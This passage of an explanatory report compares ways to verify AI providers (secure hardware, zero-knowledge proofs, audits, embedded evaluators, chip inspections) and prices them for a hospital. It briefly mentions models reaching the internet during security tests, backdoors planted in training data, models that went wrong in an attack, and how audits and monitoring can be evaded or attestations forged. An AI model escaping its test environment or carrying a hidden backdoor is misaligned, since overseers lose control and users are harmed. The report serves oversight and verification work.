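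An honest host can still make mistakes. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by outside organisations. One of these organisations, the security company Irregular, had meant to isolate its test environment. Another, the UK's AI Security Institute, had deliberately allowed internet access to make its tests realistic. Providers also have reason to keep their model weights on their own systems because, according to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

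Protected hardware can take over part of the host's job. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested its PySyft framework with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute on NVIDIA H100s. The aim was to evaluate a model without giving the evaluator the model or the company the test questions. Brundage and colleagues report that the pilots have covered only small systems that no customer uses.

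The hospital could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines. It would check the downloaded weights against the published commitment, choose its own settings and keep every record in the building. This would give it all the computation guarantees without any proof or attestation. It would still lack the behaviour guarantees, because an open model can also contain a backdoor. The hospital also couldn't run a closed model this way, even if it were better.

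A customer this small pays mostly for staff and idle equipment. A billion tokens a year averages only 32 tokens per second. A hosted service would charge the hospital a few thousand dollars a year, at the few dollars per million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues cite. If an engineer earning $200,000 spent a fifth of her time looking after the hospital's own server, that time alone would cost $40,000, or four cents a request. The hospital's staff could still leak the records.

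### Four levels of audit

Human auditors are the main source of evidence about behaviour. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion and how much access that confidence requires.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
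| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; safety-related internal messages; continuous monitoring | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
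| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice site inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say these estimates are loose and very uncertain. Even the cheapest audit would cost about a hundred times what the hospital pays for its tokens, so an audit makes sense only if many customers share the cost or the provider pays for it.

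At level 1 the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and interviews staff about whether they follow the written policies. The auditor also uses statistical signatures of the model's replies to check that customers receive the same model that was examined. Level 1 doesn't include this check, so a hospital relying on a level 1 audit would need separate evidence that it is using the audited model.

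Audits at the two highest levels depend on the technical methods they might seem to replace. Level 3 requires cryptographic records of where models came from and how the company used its chips. Level 4 adds hardware attestation, and auditors would destroy some chips to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon.

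An auditor with this much access could also leak what she learns. Companies can make her sign a confidentiality agreement, give her a monitored laptop or let her read documents only on their premises. In takeovers, "clean teams" can see a rival's confidential data but take no part in decisions that could exploit it. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

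### What evaluators saw inside the companies

METR's work with Anthropic shows that an outsider with moderate access can contradict a company in public. For a review in October 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In May 2026, after reading five passages missing from the public version and asking the company more than two dozen questions, METR published a critical review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a staff survey whose sample size, question design and framing made it weak evidence of risk.

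Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to be present much earlier. Until recently they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But the models in the Hugging Face attack went wrong earlier in development, and a company's staff may use a dangerous model internally long before customers can. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and how it reacts to warnings, which nobody can learn by querying the model.

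Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic equipment, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. According to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

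The first results came in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The two assessments covered different subjects, but the contrast suggests that evaluators with deeper access see more evidence that companies are unwilling to publish.

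OpenAI's assessors work under narrower terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research gets relevant code and training results and can query unfinished models. But OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

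Access to people is also limited. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators are overlooking. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

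In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed that account. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear can make an audit worse, because an auditor who knows only what a company chose to record depends on employees to learn the rest.

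Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems right. The assessors may find serious problems within their assigned areas, but they can't vouch for the company as a whole.

### Who asks for audits, and who pays

Much of the recent pressure for audits in the United States has been political. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see and what the public learns. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest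 and publishing results, but OpenAI negotiated them with assessors it had chosen.

Laws add another kind of pressure. Brundage and colleagues note that the risks they want auditors to cover largely match those in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. They also recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. A public hospital could then demand evidence that it could never afford to commission. Courts can also penalise developers after the fact. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

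Who pays an evaluator affects its independence. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Nonprofits can use their own money instead. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough for dozens of level 2 audits at the estimated minimum price, though METR has other work to pay for. Brundage and colleagues would require level 3 auditors to get their money from someone other than the company they audit.

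Auditors also need a way to respond when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing, under which an auditor who is refused access without good reason should assume the worst about what the company is hiding. This protects relying parties only if the auditor can publish that conclusion and the company can't easily switch to a more lenient one.

### Counting chips and sending inspectors

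An inspector in a data centre can count processors but can't see which weights they are running, so physical inspection is of little use to the hospital. It is more useful to a state that wants to know whether a rival could be training a forbidden model, because training a large model takes many chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start immediately with simple methods. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removed any. In more advanced methods, chips would report their own location, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report. Scher and Thiergart expect that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

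A chip count limits what a state can do but doesn't show what it is doing. To rule out a secret training run, inspectors would also need a record of how the state used its chips, and would have to check enough entries to show that the unexplained hours couldn't add up to a violation. A state could also spread the training over several small sites. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second per chip, the figure Gloria Z uses, 5,000 chips at full speed would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 56 hours. Inspectors would therefore have to watch fairly small data centres as well as the largest.

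Restricting the cables between chips could reduce the work. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. Such a group can send and receive text but can't exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model jointly with other groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. They would still have to trust the count of chips, which depends on controlling smuggling, and the method would not stop a state from using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

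States have long experience with inspections, but they usually use their own inspectors. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

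Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring and visits when something looks wrong. Their data support this less strongly than the researchers suggest, because more than half of the multilateral cases used no institutional inspectors, and the data cover what states agreed to rather than whether anyone caught a state cheating. The precedent for agreements between two rivals fits Cankaya's design, in which each state trusts only its own equipment.

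Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors at today's international agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, so a team of 30 would cost $2.4 million to $3.9 million a year in salaries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If an inspectorate had to match those salaries, the same team would cost $15 million to $90 million a year. That is affordable for a treaty covering a few large sites, but not for one covering thousands of small sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which covers more than 1,300 facilities, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, or an average of just over two per facility.

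AI is also harder to inspect than many weapons because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin, for example, has no civilian use. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. They may also lack political support. States have rarely demanded a special inspection of a suspect with a powerful ally, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger one automatically.

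### When a small chance of an audit is enough

Audits and inspections cost less if they happen rarely, and a large penalty may make rare ones sufficient. The deterrence condition in Cankaya's draft also applies to a provider that would save *G* by cheating for a year and lose *L* if caught. Its chance of being caught is the probability *a* of an audit times the probability *d* that the audit detects the cheating, so cheating doesn't pay if

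*a* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose the hospital's tokens cost $3,000 a year, and a cheaper model would save the provider $2,000 of that. If the penalty is $200,000 and an audit detects cheating 95% of the time, the hospital needs just over a 1% chance of being audited each year to make cheating unprofitable. Ninety-four such hospitals could share one audit a year, as long as the provider didn't know which one would be audited. Even at $300,000 per audit, each would pay about $3,200 a year.

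This only works if the provider would really lose $200,000. If the contract limits damages to the year's fees of $3,000, the hospital has to audit with 70% probability. If the provider can lose no more than the $2,000 it saves, even an audit every year won't deter it. A small company facing bankruptcy may be in this position whatever its contract says, because it can't pay a large penalty.

Rare, targeted cheating is also hard to deter. An audit of 299 random replies has only a 0.03% chance of finding a single false one, so the expected penalty would be $60 even with an audit every year. A provider could expect to profit from selling one false answer for more than that.

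False alarms weaken deterrence as well, because an honest provider may also have to pay. If an audit wrongly accuses an honest provider with probability *f*, the condition becomes

*a* × (*d* − *f*) × *L* > *G*.

Suppose the contract penalizes the provider if any of 299 checks raises an alarm, and each check wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. An honest provider would then face a penalty in 95% of audits, and a provider that falsifies 1% of its replies would face one in 99.8%. Because honesty would lower the chance of a penalty in an audit by less than five percentage points, the hospital would have to audit with a probability of about 21% instead of 1%. No sensible provider would sign such a contract unless a stricter test had to confirm each alarm.

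The threat must also be credible. Suppose an audit costs the hospital *c*, undetected cheating would cost it *H*, and it decides each year whether to audit. If it believes the provider cheats with probability *q*, an audit is worth the money only when *q* × *d* × *H* > *c*. If the provider never cheats, the hospital stops auditing, and then cheating pays again. In the equilibrium of this game, neither side gains by changing its behaviour:

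*a* = *G*/(*dL*) and *q* = *c*/(*dH*).

With *c* = $10,000, *H* = $500,000 and *d* = 0.95, the provider cheats about 2.1% of the time. Doubling the penalty would leave that rate unchanged, because the hospital would respond by auditing half as often. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the rate of cheating. The hospital can do better by committing in advance to an audit rate just high enough to make cheating unprofitable. For example, it could pay an auditor for non-cancellable visits on random dates.

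Rival states are harder to deter because no court can impose *L*, and the gain might be a decisive military lead. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) quotes the American official Paul Nitze, who wanted treaty inspections to detect a significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. This requires frequent inspections and quick results. Mittelsteadt adds that inspections can still deter a state that is unsure whether it would be caught.

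A penalty can't directly deter a fault the provider doesn't know about. If an outsider has planted a backdoor in the training data, the provider isn't choosing to cheat, so the threat of an audit can only give it a reason to search its own model more carefully.

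## The same job priced by each method

A hospital deciding what to add to its contract needs to know what each method would cost for the same job. Few researchers have compared prices directly, and the published comparisons cover very small models or depend on simulations and projections.

### Published comparisons

The earliest estimates are for image classifiers. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) combined proofs with financial incentives so that a customer could verify a model's accuracy without seeing its weights. The customer's computer could check a proof in 10 seconds. The main alternative, multi-party computation that withstands cheating, could take 657 seconds and 550 GB of data per example, even on toy datasets. The paper also estimated the cost of running its protocols, but for a classifier with a few million weights,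 so those prices are now mainly of historical interest.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues set out to compare plain inference, full proofs, sampled proofs, TEEs and multi-party computation in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025). They measured the first three on one Apple computer. Their smallest model, with 110 parameters, took 4.7 microseconds to make a prediction. Proving that prediction took 594 milliseconds, about 126,000 times as long. Proving a random tenth of the predictions cut the average to 58.8 milliseconds per prediction, and proving one in a thousand cut it to 1.49 milliseconds.

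The last figure is unreliable because each test used only 300 inputs. At a rate of one proof per thousand inputs, most tests would include no proof. With a slightly larger model, the sampled version ran faster than plain inference, presumably because the sample was empty. The figures for TEEs and multi-party computation come from other papers, which used different models and hardware. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit an occasional audit of a single decision, while sampling and TEEs suit a steady stream of requests. This conclusion is sensible, but it follows more from how the methods work than from their measurements.

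They also point out that a provider can prove things about an approved model while running another one in production. The hospital avoids this problem only if the proof covers the reply its doctor received.

In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), who work for DGrid AI, propose running the model in a TEE and requiring a cryptographic proof for about 1% of requests. They estimate from a simulation that this adds $0.07 per query, of which $0.05 pays for publishing data on the Ethereum blockchain and $0.02 for checking the hardware's signature there. The total leaves out the occasional proofs, although the paper's formula includes them. Checking a proof costs $45 in their table, so checking 1% of requests would add an average of $0.45 per query and raise the total to $0.52.

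The $45 is doubtful too. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and Chan and colleagues estimate that checking a proof takes 350,000 units and checking a signature takes 40,000. The proof should therefore cost about nine times as much to check, but in their dollar figures it costs 2,250 times as much. The hospital doesn't need a blockchain anyway. At $0.07 per query, it would pay $70,000 a year in blockchain fees for queries that use about $3,000 worth of tokens.

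*AZR* (Virani, 2026), a University of Colorado thesis, proposes choosing the method separately for each request, using a score that combines the money at stake, the likelihood of an attack and the sensitivity of the data. Requests with low scores get a TEE, middle scores add a period in which outsiders can challenge the result, and high scores add a proof. Virani reports that this saves 61% of the blockchain fees of proving everything if 40% of requests have low scores, 40% middle and 20% high. But the listed fees average 136,000 gas for this mix, against 265,000 for proving everything, a saving of 49%. Virani gets a lower average by processing requests in batches of ten, although the formula for batching adds a cost instead of removing one.

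The thesis projects that one proof would take four hours for a language model with 7 billion parameters, though Virani describes the projections for this model as indicative only. The thesis's 48-minute figure is an average over all requests, including the 80% that get no proof. FlashProve, released six months later, needs about a minute for a short text with a much larger model.

Choosing a method by risk is still a good idea, but relying on a single score can lead to the wrong choice. With Virani's weights, a highly sensitive patient record with no money at stake and little risk of attack scores 0.30, just enough for the middle group. To challenge that result, outsiders would have to rerun the computation, which would require access to the record.

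### A formula for the yearly cost

None of these studies prices the hospital's job, but a simple formula can:

*C* = *F* + *kc* + *pL*.

*F* is again the fixed cost, such as a lawyer's or engineer's time or a share of an audit. *k* is the number of checks per year, and *c* is the cost of each check, including computing, storage and anyone's time. *p* is the probability that a failure happens during the year and the method misses it, and *L* is the loss from such a failure.

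The last term is the hardest to estimate and often the largest. It also has to refer to a particular failure, because a proof lowers *p* for a swapped model but not for a leaked record or a wrong dose.

Timing also affects *L*. The hospital can prevent the harm if it checks a proof before the doctor acts. If it checks a sample at the end of the month, it learns about the harm afterwards and can only claim damages and prevent further harm.

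### The hospital's bill

The prices below are assumptions, because rental rates vary by supplier and over time: $3 an hour for an H100, $0.05 an hour for one processor thread, and $20 a month to store a terabyte. An engineer costs $200,000 a year. The hospital already pays about $3,000 a year for its tokens.

At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, proving a million requests of 1,024 tokens takes

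1,000,000 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 9.3 million seconds ≈ 2,590 H100-hours,

which costs about $7,800. Checking every proof on a single thread takes 21 million seconds, or about 5,800 hours, and costs $290. The proofs fill about 19 terabytes, and storing them for a year costs about $4,500. The total is about $12,600, or 1.26 cents per request. Proving a random 1% takes about 26 H100-hours and costs about $126 in all.

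FlashProve achieved this speed under conditions that differ from ordinary serving, including integer arithmetic, short texts and no random word choice. Infobae reports that FlashProve's developers also used a third party's 4-bit version of the model. The hospital would have to accept the same restrictions to get this price.

Other provers would cost more. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. If they all ran on an H100, proving the hospital's requests would cost between $17,000 and $770,000. The paper also describes a rerun of zkLLM in a somewhat different configuration, which took about 1.9 times as long as zkLLM's developers had reported, so a careful buyer would allow for at least double the published time. Storage could become cheaper because *FlashProve-Next*'s proof files are 8 MiB, less than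 half the size of FlashProve's, but its developers have tested them only on a very small circuit.

The other methods need less arithmetic:

- A TEE that costs 7.4% of a server's speed requires 8% more hardware, or about $240 on a $3,000 bill.
- To recompute a few hundred replies, the evaluator could rent eight H100s for one day each quarter. That costs about $2,300, nearly all of it for having the model ready.
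- With multi-party computation at the 38 minutes per 100 tokens that Pal and colleagues measured, a million replies of 500 tokens would take 3.2 million hours. At the price of one H100, that is about $9.5 million, for a much smaller model.
- If the hospital runs an open model on its own H100, it pays about $26,000 for the hardware and $40,000 for a fifth of an engineer. It saves the $3,000 for tokens, so the net cost is about $63,000.
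- A level 1 audit at $300,000 costs $3,000 per hospital if 100 hospitals share it.
- A sealed model that reads every conversation once to look for misuse costs about as much as the original tokens plus 8%, or $3,200.
- If a doctor spends a minute checking each reply and earns $100 an hour, the checking costs $1.67 million.

| Method | Added cost per year | Protects patient records | Proves which model answered | Tests behaviour |
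|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract alone | $16,000 in the first year | Promise only | Promise only | No |
| TEE | $240 | Yes, unless someone attacks the hardware | Yes, with the same exception | No |
| Recomputing a few hundred replies | $2,300 | No | Statistically | No |
| Proofs for 1% of requests | $126 | No | For the sample, and statistically for the rest | No |
| Proofs for all requests | $12,600 | No | Yes | No |
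| Multi-party computation | $9.5 million or more | Yes, if the servers don't collude | Only with a further check | No |
| Open model on the hospital's own server | $63,000 | Yes, from the provider | Yes | No |
| Weekly misuse check by a sealed model | $3,200 | Limits what the provider learns | No | Looks for misuse by customers |
| Shared level 1 audit | $3,000 | No | No | Yes, within the limits of its tests |
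| Doctor checks every reply | $1.67 million | No | No | Yes, for errors the doctor can see |

The hospital needs at least one method from each of the last three columns, so the cheapest row is not the best value. Proofs appear in only one of those columns.

The table also leaves out the engineering work of connecting a prover or an attestation check to a live service. If that took an engineer three months, it would cost $50,000, nearly 400 times the yearly cost of the sampled proofs. If 100 customers shared the cost, each would pay $500. The price of verifiable trust for a hospital may therefore depend more on whether the provider builds the system once for all its customers than on the speed of the prover.

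### Evaluations with a proof attached

A proof can provide some evidence about a model's behaviour if it covers an evaluation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer run its secret model on a test dataset, prove that the model produced each output, and combine the proofs into an attestation of the model's score. Anyone could then check the score without access to the weights.

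To measure a model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs at most about 9,600 independent test questions. Proofs for all of them would cost about $120, at 1.26 cents each. The proofs would replace only a small part of the work in a $300,000 audit. Somebody still has to write test questions that resemble the hospital's work, keep the developer from training on them, and judge whether a good score means safe medical advice.

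### A large overhead on a small bill

FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times applies to a cheap computation. Dividing 2,590 hours by that overhead gives 28 to 36 hours, so an ordinary server could process the hospital's text for about $80 to $110 if it only had to read it. Writing replies takes longer, and the price of tokens also has to cover idle machines, staff and the cost of developing the model.

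For the hospital, 1.26 cents per request is less than 1% of the cost of the minute a doctor might spend reading the reply. But the provider would have to charge separately for a full set of proofs, because it costs about four times what the hospital pays for its tokens. A provider that proved every customer's requests would also need dozens of times its current capacity.

Sampled proofs can cost less than recomputation, despite the overhead. The ordinary server in FlashProve's comparison used eight H100s. According to Help Net Security, the prover loads the weights one layer at a time, so it needs only one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and a host machine with about 290 GB. The evaluator's rented servers cost $2,300 a year even if it checks very little, and that would pay for about 180,000 proofs. Once somebody has built the system, proofs are cheaper for an evaluator that needs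 fewer than that each year.

### Where the ranking changes

The cheapest method depends on the number of requests. A clinic with 10,000 requests a year could prove all of them for $126, while a $16,000 contract would cost it $1.60 per request. For large customers, running an open model themselves can be cheaper. A server of its own costs the hospital about $66,000 a year, while a hosted model with full proofs costs $15,600 per million requests, so the server is cheaper above about 4.3 million requests a year. If the hosted model uses a TEE instead of proofs, the break-even point is about 20 million. Both break-even points hold only if one H100 can handle the load, even at busy times.

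If the hospital must keep its records secret from the provider, it can't rely on proofs alone. Its realistic choices are a TEE and its own server, which costs about $63,000 more. If a leak would cost $10 million, the server is worth the money when it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A hospital with weak security might not achieve that reduction, because its own staff and network would become the main risk.

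The size of the loss determines how many replies to prove. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the provider falsifies 1% of its replies during the year, and that undetected cheating would cost the hospital $500,000. With no checks, the expected loss is $25,000. Proving 299 random replies costs less than $4 and reduces the expected loss to $1,250. Proving 10,000 replies costs $126 and reduces the expected loss almost to zero, so proving the other 990,000 would add practically nothing against this kind of cheating.

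They are useful against a provider that falsifies a single reply. A 1% sample would miss it 99% of the time. Full proofs cost about $12,500 more than the sample, so they pay for themselves if

*q* × 0.99 × *L* > $12,500,

where *q* is the chance of such an attack. If *q* is one in a thousand, the loss has to exceed about $12.6 million. If *q* is 1%, it has to exceed about $1.3 million. The hospital can often do better by proving all of its riskiest requests and a sample of the others. If 10,000 requests a year concern doses, it could prove every one of them for $126.

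This works only if the risky requests are easy to identify. The doctor also has to wait a minute or more for each proof.

The provider's hostility matters more for TEEs than for the other methods. Against a provider that is careless, or cheats only when it is easy, a TEE is clearly the best value because $240 both protects the records and verifies the model's identity. A determined provider with physical access could forge the attestation using inexpensive equipment. Adding proofs for 1% of requests, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would expose a widespread model swap even if the attestation were forged. With a possible loss of $500,000, the extra $126 for proofs is worth paying if the chance of such an attack exceeds about one in 4,000. The prover would also have to run inside the TEE, since it needs to read the records. The proofs would not stop a provider that had broken the hardware from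 copying those records.

Between rival states, these prices hardly matter because the possible loss is so large that even a small difference in *p* outweighs the cost of computing. A state might reasonably pay for full recomputation on equipment it controls and for inspectors to look for undeclared sites.

### Would simpler methods be enough?

A hospital administrator could make a good case for ignoring proofs. The provider would save perhaps $2,000 a year by swapping in a cheaper model, and an established company would risk far more than that in lost business. The hospital needs a contract anyway, because a proof doesn't make anyone pay damages. The most likely harm is that the right model gives the wrong dose, which no proof of computation can detect, so extra money should go to better evaluations and doctors' time. If the provider lets the evaluator keep a copy of the weights, recomputing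 a few hundred replies catches accidental faults and large-scale swaps for about $2,300, without building a prover. FlashProve also can't handle long patient records.

This argument is largely right for a hospital that buys from a well-known provider today. A contract, a TEE and a share of a level 1 audit would cost about $19,000 in the first year and would cover records, identity and behaviour. Full proofs would add two thirds to that cost but remove only a small part of the remaining risk.

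The argument is weaker as a case against verifiable evidence in general, because the TEE in that package is a form of verifiable trust and costs far less than the lawyer. The audit is worth less without the TEE or some other check of identity. The argument also assumes a provider with a reputation and money to lose. An anonymous reseller has neither, so a contract with one leaves *p* almost unchanged.

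Sampled proofs are most useful when a provider refuses to let anyone else hold its weights, which rules out recomputation by the evaluator. In the example with a 5% chance of cheating, they would save the hospital nearly $25,000 a year in expected losses. If the hospital had to pay the $50,000 for engineering by itself, it would need just over two years to recover the money.
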